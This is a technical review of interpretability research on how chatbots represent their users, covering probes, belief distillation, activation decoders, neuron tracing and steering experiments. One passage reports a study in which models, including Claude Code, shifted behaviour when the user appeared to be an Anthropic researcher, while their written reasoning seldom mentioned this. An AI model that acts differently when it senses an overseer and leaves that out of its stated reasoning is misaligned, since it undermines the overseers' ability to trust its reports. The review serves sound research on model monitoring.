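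A more useful control tests for the shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that might have succeeded by detecting a state's position in the text. One of its controls gave all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A dashboard's probe might similarly rely on a conversation's topic. GPT-4 counted 171 topics in TalkTuner's age conversations, and a builder could shuffle the age labels among conversations on the same topic. If the probe scored 0.98 with the true labels and still 0.90 after the shuffle, most of its accuracy would come from topic.

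*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

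A probe is less likely to do well by accident on data from a different source, provided that a word-based classifier is tested on the same data for comparison. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) is a good example. It trained a probe and a word-based classifier on the same synthetic conversations, and the word-based classifier did significantly worse on the separate evaluation datasets. Without such a test, a builder may not notice how narrow a probe is. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of probes trained on explicit cues fell from 0.98 or more to about 0.4 on natural conversations.

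A probe can beat the word counter and still display misleading percentages, so its calibration needs a separate check on real users. This takes more people than the 19 in Chen and colleagues' TalkTuner study. Even with 100 independent readings near 80%, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The PRISM and Community Alignment collections include self-reported age, gender and education, but no direct measure of class. Chen and colleagues did not ask their participants about class either, so they could not check the dashboard's class percentages against real people.

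The most direct check uses conversations whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes identified the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. A test set for user attributes might include a 15-year-old who asks about pensions for a school project, or a retired man who wants to learn a skateboard trick. Each conversation must still contain enough for a careful reader to work out the answer, because the model's activations can't supply what the text leaves out. A builder could have people label the conversations, then keep those they label correctly and a classifier that only counts words gets wrong.

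Real conversations are less revealing than role-play, but they contain shortcuts too. Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose probes did only modestly better than guessing on real conversations, point out that younger users are more likely to discuss job searches. An age probe could beat guessing by detecting that topic. Testing it only on users discussing job searches would remove this advantage.

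## Reading the model's own belief about the user

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to prepare for a welding test, and it answers as it would answer a man. A readout that shows "male" correctly reports the chatbot's inference, even though the user is a woman. A researcher who scores readouts against users' real attributes would count this as an error, and would count "female" as a success even if nothing in the answer depended on it. TalkTuner's labels have a similar drawback because they record the role assigned to an invented user, and Llama-2-Chat may have inferred something different.

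If a dashboard is meant to explain the chatbot's answers, it is better judged against what the chatbot believes about the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research lab Transluce, gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the model quotes the rate against the euro, and also answers "Paris" when the user asks for the capital, it is treating the user as French. "Belief" here means a consistent pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the model is conscious.

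If a probe is meant to read the model's own belief about the user, a higher score against users' real traits isn't necessarily better. Suppose the model's belief about gender matches the user 70% of the time. A probe that reports this belief perfectly scores 70% against users' real gender. A probe that scores 80% must contradict the model's belief in at least one conversation in ten.

Researchers have tried to read a chatbot's belief about its user by asking the chatbot, by compressing its answers into a short vector, by training a second model to answer questions about the chatbot's activations, and by tracing individual neurons.

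### Asking the chatbot

Asking the model directly takes little effort and needs no access to activations. Choi and colleagues tried it on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked either an open question, such as "What gender do you think I am?", or a multiple-choice question, and averaged the multiple-choice results over different wordings and orders.

Asking the 8B model often worked well, especially with multiple-choice questions. It tended to work less well for gender than for other attributes, which Choi and colleagues say is because gender is more controversial to name. Asking the 70B model about gender failed badly. In real conversations from PRISM, it gave the participant's correct gender 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% of the time when asked a multiple-choice one. A model that lacked evidence could do better by picking "male" or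 "female" at random, so the low scores must come from how the larger model responds to the question, perhaps by declining or choosing a non-committal option. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

Another approach is to read the reasoning that recent models write before they answer. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions the user when the user's identity affects the outcome. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, tasks unrelated to the user, with an email address and a short note on the user's name and job in its context. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's stated confidence that it would act on its own decisions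 was five percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Yet across the main experiment, a judge model found an explicit mention of the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials.

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families. In the runs with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Models that mentioned the user less often did not show correspondingly smaller changes in behaviour.

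The judge had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, so it may have missed some mentions. The user's identity was also already in the context, so the model did not have to infer it from small talk. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users, so it did not conceal that it recognised people. A chatbot may therefore identify the user correctly when asked, but give no sign that the user's identity affected its other answers.

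### How Belief Self-Distillation works

Holmov and colleagues also begin by asking the model about the user, but they use its answers to train a readout. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, learns a short vector that lets the model give the same answers without seeing the conversation. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

The readout covers 13 attributes, but not age. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern the user's attitude and manner, such as trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user means well. The conversations came from two public collections, with about 27,000 real chats from WildChat and about 31,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. More than half of the data therefore consists of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, though Holmov and colleagues call it natural because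 nobody inserted a cue about the user.

For each conversation and attribute, they put several multiple-choice questions to the model and recorded the probability it gave to each option letter. Language models often favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so the options rotate between versions. With invented numbers for education, the correction works like this:

| Version | A | B |
|---|---|---|
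| 1 | school: 0.6 | university: 0.4 |
| 2 | university: 0.8 | school: 0.2 |

The model assigns A the higher probability both times. Averaging gives 0.4 for school and 0.6 for university, whereas school had the higher probability in the first version alone. The real procedure uses at least four versions with different wordings. Holmov and colleagues define the model's belief as the resulting list of probabilities, b.

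They then run two copies of the same model and keep the parameters of both fixed. The "teacher" reads the conversation. The "student" sees only the multiple-choice question, so it has no information about this particular user. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activations at the last position of the conversation, h, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

v = A h

A second matrix, B, expands this user vector and adds it to the student's activations while the student processes the question:

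h_student → h_student + B v

The student answers, which gives a second list of probabilities, b̂. Training adjusts only A and B, to make b̂ as close as possible to b. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ b ln(b / b̂)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and training averages it over conversations and attributes. If the belief is 0.4 school and 0.6 university, the penalty is zero when the student answers 0.4 and 0.6, 0.02 when it answers 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.75 when it answers 0.9 and 0.1. The student gets all its information about the user through the 128 numbers, so A must keep the information that determines the answers and can drop the rest.

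Nobody labels the conversations, and the method needs no invented users, but the builder still chooses the attributes and their possible values. Income can only be low, middle or high, and education can only be "school" or "university".

The model's beliefs are not very steady. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions of a question produced the model's most common answer, depending on the model. The minimum possible for an attribute with two values is 50%. Some answers also hardly varied between users. Llama-3.1-8B assigned a university education to 94% of the conversations, so a dashboard would show almost every user the same education level.

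### How well the vector captures the answers

Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on the user vectors to predict the model's own top answer. The probes were right 75% to 77% of the time, against 79% to 80% for probes on the full activations and about 40% for probes on random vectors. Compressing the activations to a thirty-second of their size lowered accuracy by only a few points. But random vectors are a weak comparison, and Holmov and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so some of this accuracy may come from vocabulary.

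They also tested probes trained to recognise explicit cues, which are statements about the user such as "I don't have much money". They put these cues in front of 100 everyday requests. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.34. Each range covers the three models.

| Probe trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
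| Activations after explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Activations from natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| User vectors from natural conversations | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

Probes trained on cues do little better than guessing on natural conversations. A misplaced cutoff between categories can't fully explain this, because the probes also get worse at ranking users. Their area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, drops from 1.00 to about 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on natural conversations reach about 0.92.

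However, the natural conversations differ from the cue prompts in length and style as well as in their labels, which are the model's answers to questions instead of a researcher's cue. The cue probes may fail because the model represents a stated attribute differently from an inferred one, as Holmov and colleagues suggest, or because the probes learned to detect one sentence in a short prompt. Either way, a builder can't assume that a probe that scores 0.99 on cue prompts will work in practice. The probes trained on natural conversations score only 0.58 to 0.72 when a user states the attribute outright, which is when a wrong reading would annoy her most.

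### Changing the belief

The same vector can change the model's answers. Holmov and colleagues compute the average user vector for conversations in which the model believed the user was male, and another for those in which it believed the user was female. To turn "male" into "female", they subtract the male average from the female average, add the difference to the activations through B, and ask the multiple-choice questions again. Ordinary steering does the same with averages of the full activations. The table gives the share of answers that flipped, over 86 pairs of values and 50 conversations per pair.

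| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

All the added vectors had the same length at a given strength, so the advantage comes from their direction. The matrix B matters too. When Holmov and colleagues kept the same user vector but replaced B with a random matrix, the trained matrix did better on 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen.

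The test somewhat favours the user vector, because training optimised A and B for these questions but did not optimise ordinary steering for them. Holmov and colleagues also show that editing the vector can change a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but these are single examples and don't show how often such edits work.

Editing one attribute can change others. In Llama, an edit flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes on average. A user who corrected her gender on a dashboard might unknowingly change the chatbot's belief about her income or politics. Some attributes are also hard to edit in some models. Edits to continent flipped the answer 75% of the time in Llama but only 32% in OLMo and 18% in Qwen.

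The attributes cover the user's apparent intentions as well as demographics, and perceived intent influences whether the model refuses a request.

### The default user

Most of a user vector is the same for everyone. Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% is specific to the user. The vectors' average similarity to their overall mean is between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that they all point in the same direction. When the researchers applied the probes to the mean itself, the result for all three models was a man from Europe with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions had high confidence (0.98). The researchers suspect that this default reflects the users of WildChat more than any neutral starting point.

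A dashboard's designer has to choose what it shows before the user has revealed anything. TalkTuner starts with "unknown". A readout trained on the model's beliefs would presumably start with something close to the model's default, a European man, and the user could mistake this for a judgement about her. The designer could subtract the mean to show only how the current belief differs from the default, but this would hide the default, which may well affect the model's answers.

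The models also resemble each other in how their vectors differ between users. The three pairs of models scored 0.73 to 0.79 on a similarity measure where a random pairing scores 0.01. Holmov and colleagues then rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's and tested conversations on which the two models held different beliefs. The receiving model's probe gave the first model's belief in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation. The result bears on how such models develop, but a builder who switches models would still have to train a new readout.

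### Beliefs that nobody asked about

A chatbot might keep track of details such as a user's mortgage and company car, but infer the user's income only when a question calls for it. Similarly, a person can usually work out from memory how many windows her living room has, though she may have had no view on the number until someone asked. If chatbots work this way, the dashboard would display a belief that played no part in the chatbot's advice.

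Belief Self-Distillation rules out some of this. The teacher's activations come from the end of the conversation, before any question appears, so the question can't have added a conclusion to them. But the student is a complete language model and does see the question. If the vector contained only the mortgage and the company car, the student could still infer a high income and match the teacher's answer with an equally low loss. The vector has 128 numbers for 13 attributes, so it has room for some evidence alongside the conclusions. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how one elicits them.

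Choi and colleagues define a chatbot's belief by what its answers assume about the user, without asking it about the user directly. They add a request whose answer depends on the attribute, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the answer and picks the value that the chatbot seems to have assumed, or "none of the above". They average over several answers and call the result the revealed belief.

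This works well when the user's attribute is plain, but in real conversations the request itself often determines the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. Holmov and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, defaulted to a male user. The two teams used different conversations, but that can hardly explain why nearly every story had a female main character. When users have revealed little, the model's "belief" about their gender may come largely from the task.

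Choi and colleagues found two requests they could use to measure the 8B model's revealed belief about a user's gender in real conversations: an imaginary Wikipedia fact box and an imaginary obituary. They kept only the PRISM conversations for which both gave the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model or for any other attribute. However, a fact box about the user almost forces the model to choose a gender, while a request for a recipe does not.

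### Transluce's decoders

Choi and colleagues read such beliefs from activations using LatentQA, an existing method that trains a language model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone could ask the decoder "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" and get an answer in words. A linear probe, by contrast, needs new training for every attribute.

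The training data cover 80 attributes with between 3 and 20 values each. In each example, a hidden instruction reveals something about the user, such as that she is a mother of two, and the user then asks a question whose answer should take this into account. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's answer revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than an answer to the same question without the hidden instruction. Of 399,232 examples for the 8B model, 78,964 passed. The model had the information in every example, but in about four out of five its answer didn't clearly show it, partly because some of the examples were poor.

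The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot. Choi and colleagues feed it a row of question marks as placeholders, replace the activations at those positions with those recorded from the chatbot, and add a question. They then fine-tune it to give answers that match the revealed belief. The recorded activations come only from the user's message, which stops the decoder from copying the hidden instruction. Training used one high-end H100 graphics processor for the 8B decoder and eight for the 70B one.

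The researchers held back six attributes, including gender, age group and employment, to test the decoder on attributes it had not been trained on. It did about as well as the open question or better on most test sets. It did worse on a set of invented self-descriptions, where it had to choose the user's country, occupation or religion from about 60 options each.

The gender results on PRISM depend on whether predictions are compared with the participants' real gender or with the model's revealed belief. The 8B decoder matched the real gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on PRISM to predict the participants' real gender.

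The 73% applies only to conversations in which the fact box and the obituary agreed, which presumably makes the belief easier to read. For the 70B model, the decoder scored 47% against real gender. That is far above the 26% and 6% for asking, but always answering "male" would probably do at least as well. Without a revealed belief to compare with the decoder's answers, nobody can tell whether the decoder misread the model or the model had no clear belief about the user's gender.

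The comparison with linear probes is also uneven. The decoder received the activations of the whole user message, while the probes received only those from five positions in one middle layer. Some of the decoder's lead could come from the extra input.

Unlike a linear probe, a decoder is itself a language model, so it might report its own inference about the user instead of the chatbot's. If the activations contain traces of the words "kimchi jjigae", a Korean stew, the decoder could infer that the user is Korean even if the chatbot had not. This could be happening even when the decoder's answers match the chatbot's mistakes, because a decoder that is a copy of the chatbot would tend to make the same mistakes from the same words.

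Choi and colleagues searched the 8B model for neurons that influenced its belief about the user's country and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned these neurons up without changing the words, the chatbot's fact boxes shifted towards the chosen country. The decoder's answers followed the shift fairly closely, though it had not been trained on anything like this. The decoder must therefore respond to more than traces of the user's words. It is unknown whether it tracks age or class in the same way.

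A display can mislead by showing information that the chatbot does not use. In a different experiment, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder would give a new answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and let the chatbot continue from the altered activations. The chatbot's behaviour usually changed too when the decoder was connected to every layer, but often did not when the decoder read a single middle layer, even though that decoder's answer changed. The two designs had been about equally accurate, so a builder could not have used accuracy alone to determine which one reads something that the chatbot uses.

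### Concepts and neurons

A decoder doesn't show what in the activations led to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) addresses this with an encoder that reduces the activations to a few active concepts, from which the decoder has to answer. The decoder's training includes Choi and colleagues' questions about user beliefs. The decoder surfaced user attributes accurately and did better on the study's test tasks than LatentQA or asking the model directly. It also revealed things that models failed to report about themselves, such as their use of a hint. Someone who doubts a dashboard's reading could look at the concepts behind it, provided that the concepts have clear meanings. The concepts' descriptions became more reliable with more training data.

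Tracing neurons starts from the chatbot's own output and needs no trained readout. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributes to the score of a particular word. The method uses a simplified version of the network to calculate how fast the score changes with the neuron's activation. It then multiplies that rate by the activation and keeps the neurons with the largest products.

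In a case study on user modelling, invented users mentioned something about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asked for a Wikipedia fact box. The researchers wrote the beginning of the box up to the gender field, left the model to fill it in, and traced the word it produced. One neuron in layer 24 perfectly separated the "male" cases from the others, accounting for about 5% of the score in those cases and 1% elsewhere. Another neuron, whose automatically generated description mentions LGBTQ+ identities, separated the non-binary cases almost perfectly.

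Arora and colleagues call the data "relatively contrived", and several of the neurons seem specific to the task of filling in the box. One responds to the word "gender" and another to gender markers and the punctuation around them. Such neurons would probably be of little use in a conversation about recipes, where the model never has to write down the user's gender.

They also noticed that the model's inferences about the user appear at varying positions in the text. TalkTuner's probes and Belief Self-Distillation both read only one position, at the end, so they could miss a belief that the network stores at an earlier word and uses only when needed. A decoder that reads the whole message has a better chance of finding that belief, but it requires running a second language model alongside the chatbot.

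## Changing the inferred attribute and measuring the effect

In Zittrain's baby-shower conversation, a few words changed both the class reading and the gift suggestions, though perhaps neither change caused the other. In *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, an informal write-up of experiments on such readings, adding a luxury term like "five-star" changed the estimate of the user's socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs of prompts, while adding a budget term like "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. Adding either kind of term to a hotel request would probably change the chatbot's suggestions too, but it would also change those of a chatbot with no notion of class.

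Even an accurate probe can't rule out that the words alone changed the answer, because it only observes the activations. A probe can also miss information that the model still has. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tracked how well three models retained an attribute that simulated users stated at the start of a conversation. By the end, a probe on the model OLMo identified the stated age group only 67% of the time. But when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible age groups, the stated group was still the most probable in about 90% of cases.

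Steering is a more direct test because it changes only the activations. Garg's word counter can match a probe's accuracy, but word counts can't explain why an answer changes when the text stays the same.

### TalkTuner's intervention

TalkTuner steers Llama-2-Chat-13B by adding a vector to the residual stream:

x → x + N·v

Here x represents the activations at one layer, v is the control probe's direction for the chosen category, and N sets the strength. The researchers used N = 8 in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40 layers. The software repeats the additions until the chatbot finishes its answer. Each layer passes its output to the next, so the changes accumulate.

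The researchers judged the effect of steering by the chatbot's answers, because moving the activations along a probe's own weights automatically raises that probe's score, whether or not the chatbot's answers change. For each attribute, the chatbot answered each of 30 questions under two contrasting settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 then tried to match the two answers to the two settings, and the success rate is the share of questions it matched correctly. The researchers ran the test with the control probes' directions and again with the reading probes' directions. The intervals below are calculated from the 30 questions per attribute.

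| Attribute | Control probe | 95% interval | Reading probe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.79–0.98 | 0.80 | 0.63–0.90 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79–0.98 |

Guessing would succeed half the time. It would do as well as the weakest result, 24 of 30 for gender with the reading probe, less than once in a thousand tries. The differences between the two kinds of probe are less certain. For gender, steering succeeded on 28 questions with the control probe and 24 with the reading probe, and the intervals overlap widely. Over all four attributes, though, it succeeded on 117 of 120 questions with the control probes and 105 with the reading probes. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so steering with the control probes seems right, even though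 they are less accurate at inferring the attributes.

A comparison with random vectors of the same length would also be useful. Such vectors can disturb a model enough to change its answers, as they did in the tests by Holmov and colleagues. But the missing comparison is less serious here than in a test that counts any change as a success, because GPT-4 had to say which answer belonged to which setting. A disturbance unrelated to gender gives it no basis for doing so. Over many random vectors, the success rate should average about one half, although a single vector might happen to lean towards "male" or "female".

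A success also depends on what kind of answer GPT-4 associates with a woman or a poor person. If steering makes the chatbot's answers more stereotyped, GPT-4 can match them to the setting more easily. The score is a poor measure of answer quality, as the Hawaii example shows. A judge could match the denial of direct flights to the low class setting, and the test would record a success even though the user had received false information. A different price range would have counted in the same way.

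### From the conversation to the answer

A user's words might shape a chatbot's answer through an inferred attribute in two steps. The words would first affect the activations, and the activations would then affect the answer. Steering tests only the second step. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, covers both. It estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. For a chatbot, the cause is what the conversation reveals about the user, the mediator is the representation of the user in the activations, and the outcome is the answer.

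Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the price of a suggested gift. Write Y(w, m) for the price when the conversation has words w and the mediator has the value m. With c for a conversation that contains a cue about the user and n for a neutral one:

total effect = Y(c, m_c) − Y(n, m_n)

indirect effect = Y(n, m_c) − Y(n, m_n)

The second line keeps the neutral words but gives the mediator the value it would have had after the cue. Suppose the chatbot suggests a $50 gift in the neutral conversation, $90 in the cued one and $70 when only the mediator is changed. Half of the $40 effect then passes through the mediator. The other half takes another route, perhaps directly from a word like "five-star".

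In the 2025 workshop paper *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues on the TalkTuner team applied the idea to several open models. They describe the analysis as delicate because the cues are subtle and other variables can produce the same changes in behaviour. They separately measured how the user's attributes change the activations and how the activations change the answers. For the first, they used linear probes, and also recorded how the probes' readings changed when they deleted single words from the user's messages. For the second, they shifted the activations along a probe's direction and examined the answers to 120 requests.

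The probes were trained on role-play, but they identified the gender of real Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy without retraining. The 2024 reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on Reddit comments. The newer figure may not be an improvement, because it is a plain accuracy, which an unequal mix of men and women can raise.

For the second effect, Chen and colleagues report that answers to the same request changed dramatically, and that steering had the same effects as stating the user's attribute in the conversation. As they gradually raised the inferred socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items rose too. They conclude that the user model causally affects the answers in all the models they tested. Their poster's text doesn't give success rates, so these results can't be compared with the 93% to 100% for Llama-2-Chat.

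The comparison with stated attributes is useful because it provides a natural baseline for the steered answers. The gradual rise in prices also makes it unlikely that steering simply breaks the model, since a broken model would not be expected to raise prices in order. Neither result shows that the model would have changed its answers in the same way in response to subtle cues.

A cue may affect the representation, and steering the representation may affect the answer, without the cue affecting the answer through the representation. Suppose a remark about a factory job moves the activations one unit towards "lower class", steering moves them eight, and the answers start to change only after four. Steering would then change the answers, but the remark would have no effect on them through the representation. The formula for the indirect effect avoids this problem by using the value that the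 mediator takes after a real cue.

### Matched conversations in five models

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) used activations from conversations with cues, without scaling them up. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios, each in several versions with the same topics. In a cued version, each of the user's five messages contains one hint at a race, gender or age group, such as slang or a holiday, but never names the group. The neutral version replaces the hints with filler. Every conversation ends with the same request for five films. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. The study does not cover education or class.

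Yan and colleagues measured changes in the recommendations in two ways. The first is the distance between the plot summaries of the films in the cued and neutral lists, which reflects differences of any kind. The second is the share of the five films in the cued list that GPT-4o associates with the group the cue hints at, minus the same share in the neutral list. A person who repeated some of this tagging agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of films for race, 83% for gender and only 63% for age.

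The hints changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect in all five models. Hints that the user was white had no effect in any model, possibly because the models' default lists already resemble what they would recommend to a white user. The researchers counted a combination as changed if either measure passed the usual 5% threshold, and they didn't correct for the number of tests, so a few of the 31 may be due to chance.

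To find the layers involved, they ran the neutral conversation but replaced the activations at its last position, one layer at a time, with those from the cued conversation. They then compared the model's predictions for the first word of its answer. Let D be the divergence between the predictions after the cued and neutral conversations, and P the divergence that remains from the cued prediction after the replacement. The score for a layer is

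1 − P / (D + 0.005)

cut off at 0 and 1. If D is 0.20 and P is 0.05, the score is about 0.76, so the replacement has carried over roughly three quarters of the difference. Near the end of the network a high score is almost guaranteed, because hardly any computation is left between the activations and the predicted word. The replacement also carries over everything else that differs between the conversations, including their vocabulary.

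For the ten highest-scoring layers, the researchers calculated how far the hints had moved the activations:

signal = length of (cued activations − neutral activations) / length of the activations for the film request alone

They then checked whether conversations with a larger signal also had larger changes in their recommendations. The highest of the 80 correlations was 0.87, for plot distances in Llama-3-8B after hints that the user was Asian. For hints that the user was Black, the correlations with tagged films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the five models. But others were near zero. In Phi-4, hints that the user was an adult significantly changed the recommendations, yet the correlation was −0.02 on both measures.

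Some correlation is to be expected even if the model represents nothing about the user. The network computes its next word from the activations at the last position, so a conversation that changes them more will tend to change the answer more, whatever its topic. The signal also measures only how far the activations moved, not whether they moved towards "Black", "child" or "interested in jazz". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate demographic content from the topics that come with it. They also don't claim that the model infers an identity before it answers.

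### When a conversation gives several hints

TalkTuner's four attributes have separate controls, but a user has all four at once. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of attributes with two hints for each, for example two that suggest a Black user and two that suggest a woman. For comparison, they made versions in which neutral filler replaced one of the pairs. They then tried to reconstruct the change in activations caused by all four hints from the changes caused by each pair:

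v_AB ≈ α·v_A + β·v_B

If the changes added up, α and β would both be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across the five models, the best fit left about 35% of the length of v_AB unexplained. A fit with only one of the two components left 56% unexplained, so neither attribute had displaced the other. When the researchers used components from a different conversation in the same group, they could reconstruct almost none of v_AB. An "attribute direction" averaged over many users therefore misses much of what happens in any one conversation.

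When two attributes were changed together, the recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes, measured by plot distance. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure. Any rewording of a conversation can swap a film or two, and adding two distances counts that background variation twice. For example, if rewording contributes 0.1 and each attribute another 0.1, the two separate distances add up to 0.4, but the combined distance is 0.3 even if the attributes' effects add perfectly. The tagged films fit this explanation, because after subtracting the neutral list, the share tagged for the first attribute in each pair differed from simple addition by only 0.0007 on average.

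There were exceptions. In Llama-3-8B, for example, hinting that the user was Black instead of white raised the share of films tagged for race by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 when they suggested a man. Only 12 of 405 such comparisons remained significant after correction, and none of those were in Mistral or Qwen3-8B. So on some models, the effect of changing one attribute may depend on another that the user hasn't changed.

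### Removing the signal or asking the model to ignore it

Adding a vector shows what a representation can do. Removing it comes closer to showing what the representation was doing already. Yan and colleagues averaged the changes in activations into one direction v of length 1 for each attribute. They then reduced the activations h along it while the model answered:

h → h − α(v·h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along v, and a larger α reverses its sign. If that part is 3, it becomes 0 with α = 1 and −12 with α = 5. Results at high strengths therefore describe a model pushed away from the attribute rather than a model that lacks it.

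Yan and colleagues tested removal on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and compared it with a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. By plot distance, removal matched or beat the prompt in 16 of 18 cases, by a factor of up to 9.2 on Qwen3-8B. However, when they discuss whether the removal is selective, they point out that any edit that changes the list scores well on this measure. The share of films tagged for the attribute is a better guide, and the table shows how it changed in conversations with both race and gender hints.

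| Model | Attribute | Direction removed | Prompt to ignore demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Race | −0.030 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | +0.014 | −0.076 |
| Mistral-7B | Race | +0.006 | +0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | −0.169 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | −0.092 | −0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender | −0.002 | +0.011 |

A change of −0.169 is a little less than one film in a list of five. Across all pairs of attributes, removal left a smaller share of tagged films than the prompt did in all six cases on Qwen3-8B, though in one of them the share still rose slightly. On Llama-3-8B, the prompt did better in four of six cases. The comparison was tilted toward removal because the researchers chose the best removal strength for each case but had only one version of the prompt. Depending on the model, someone who wants a chatbot to ignore her gender may do as well by asking it to, though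 on Mistral asking could make matters worse.

Removing one attribute sometimes affected the other. The share of films tagged with the removed attribute fell significantly in 7 of the 18 cases, and the other attribute's share stayed unchanged in three of those. When the researchers removed race from Qwen3-8B in conversations that also had age hints, the share of race-tagged films fell by 0.130 and the share of age-tagged films fell by 0.104. Holmov and colleagues saw similar leakage when they edited beliefs.

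The most convincing result comes from setting α = 1, which deletes the race direction from Qwen3-8B. In the same race-and-age conversations, this lowered the share of race-tagged films by 0.060, or about a third of a film per list, while a change of equal size in a random direction raised it by 0.009. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. This is good evidence that the unsteered model was using information along the race direction, although that information may be about topic as much as race.

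### What a successful intervention leaves open

TalkTuner's results don't include a deletion test like this one. They show that the control directions can change Llama-2-Chat's answers, but the model may not normally use those directions to tailor answers to its users.

The additions may be larger than anything ordinary conversation produces. Repeated through ten layers, they could activate later parts of the network that a remark about grandchildren never would. The directions may also represent more than the attribute. A probe trained on role-play mixes "upper class" with the hotels and brands that upper-class characters mention, so the vector could make the chatbot behave as if the conversation had been about luxury, and GPT-4 would still match its answer to the "upper" setting.

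A direct test would take unsteered conversations that change the chatbot's answers, delete the control direction with α = 1, and check whether the answers return to those a neutral conversation gives. It would also need random deletions of the same size for comparison, and conversations that hint at the attribute without naming a related product. If the answers did not return, the result would still be ambiguous, because a deletion at one position in the text could leave a copy of the attribute elsewhere. Arora and colleagues found that a model's inferences about its user have no fixed position. A dashboard might also keep displaying an attribute that had stopped influencing the answers. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after they removed it.

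A TalkTuner user can "pin" an attribute to a category of her choice, and the software then adds that category's vector while the chatbot writes. If the published success rates hold for her questions, she will usually get an answer that GPT-4 would classify as suited to that category. Pinning therefore gives her a form of control over the answers, whether or not the chatbot had used the attribute before.

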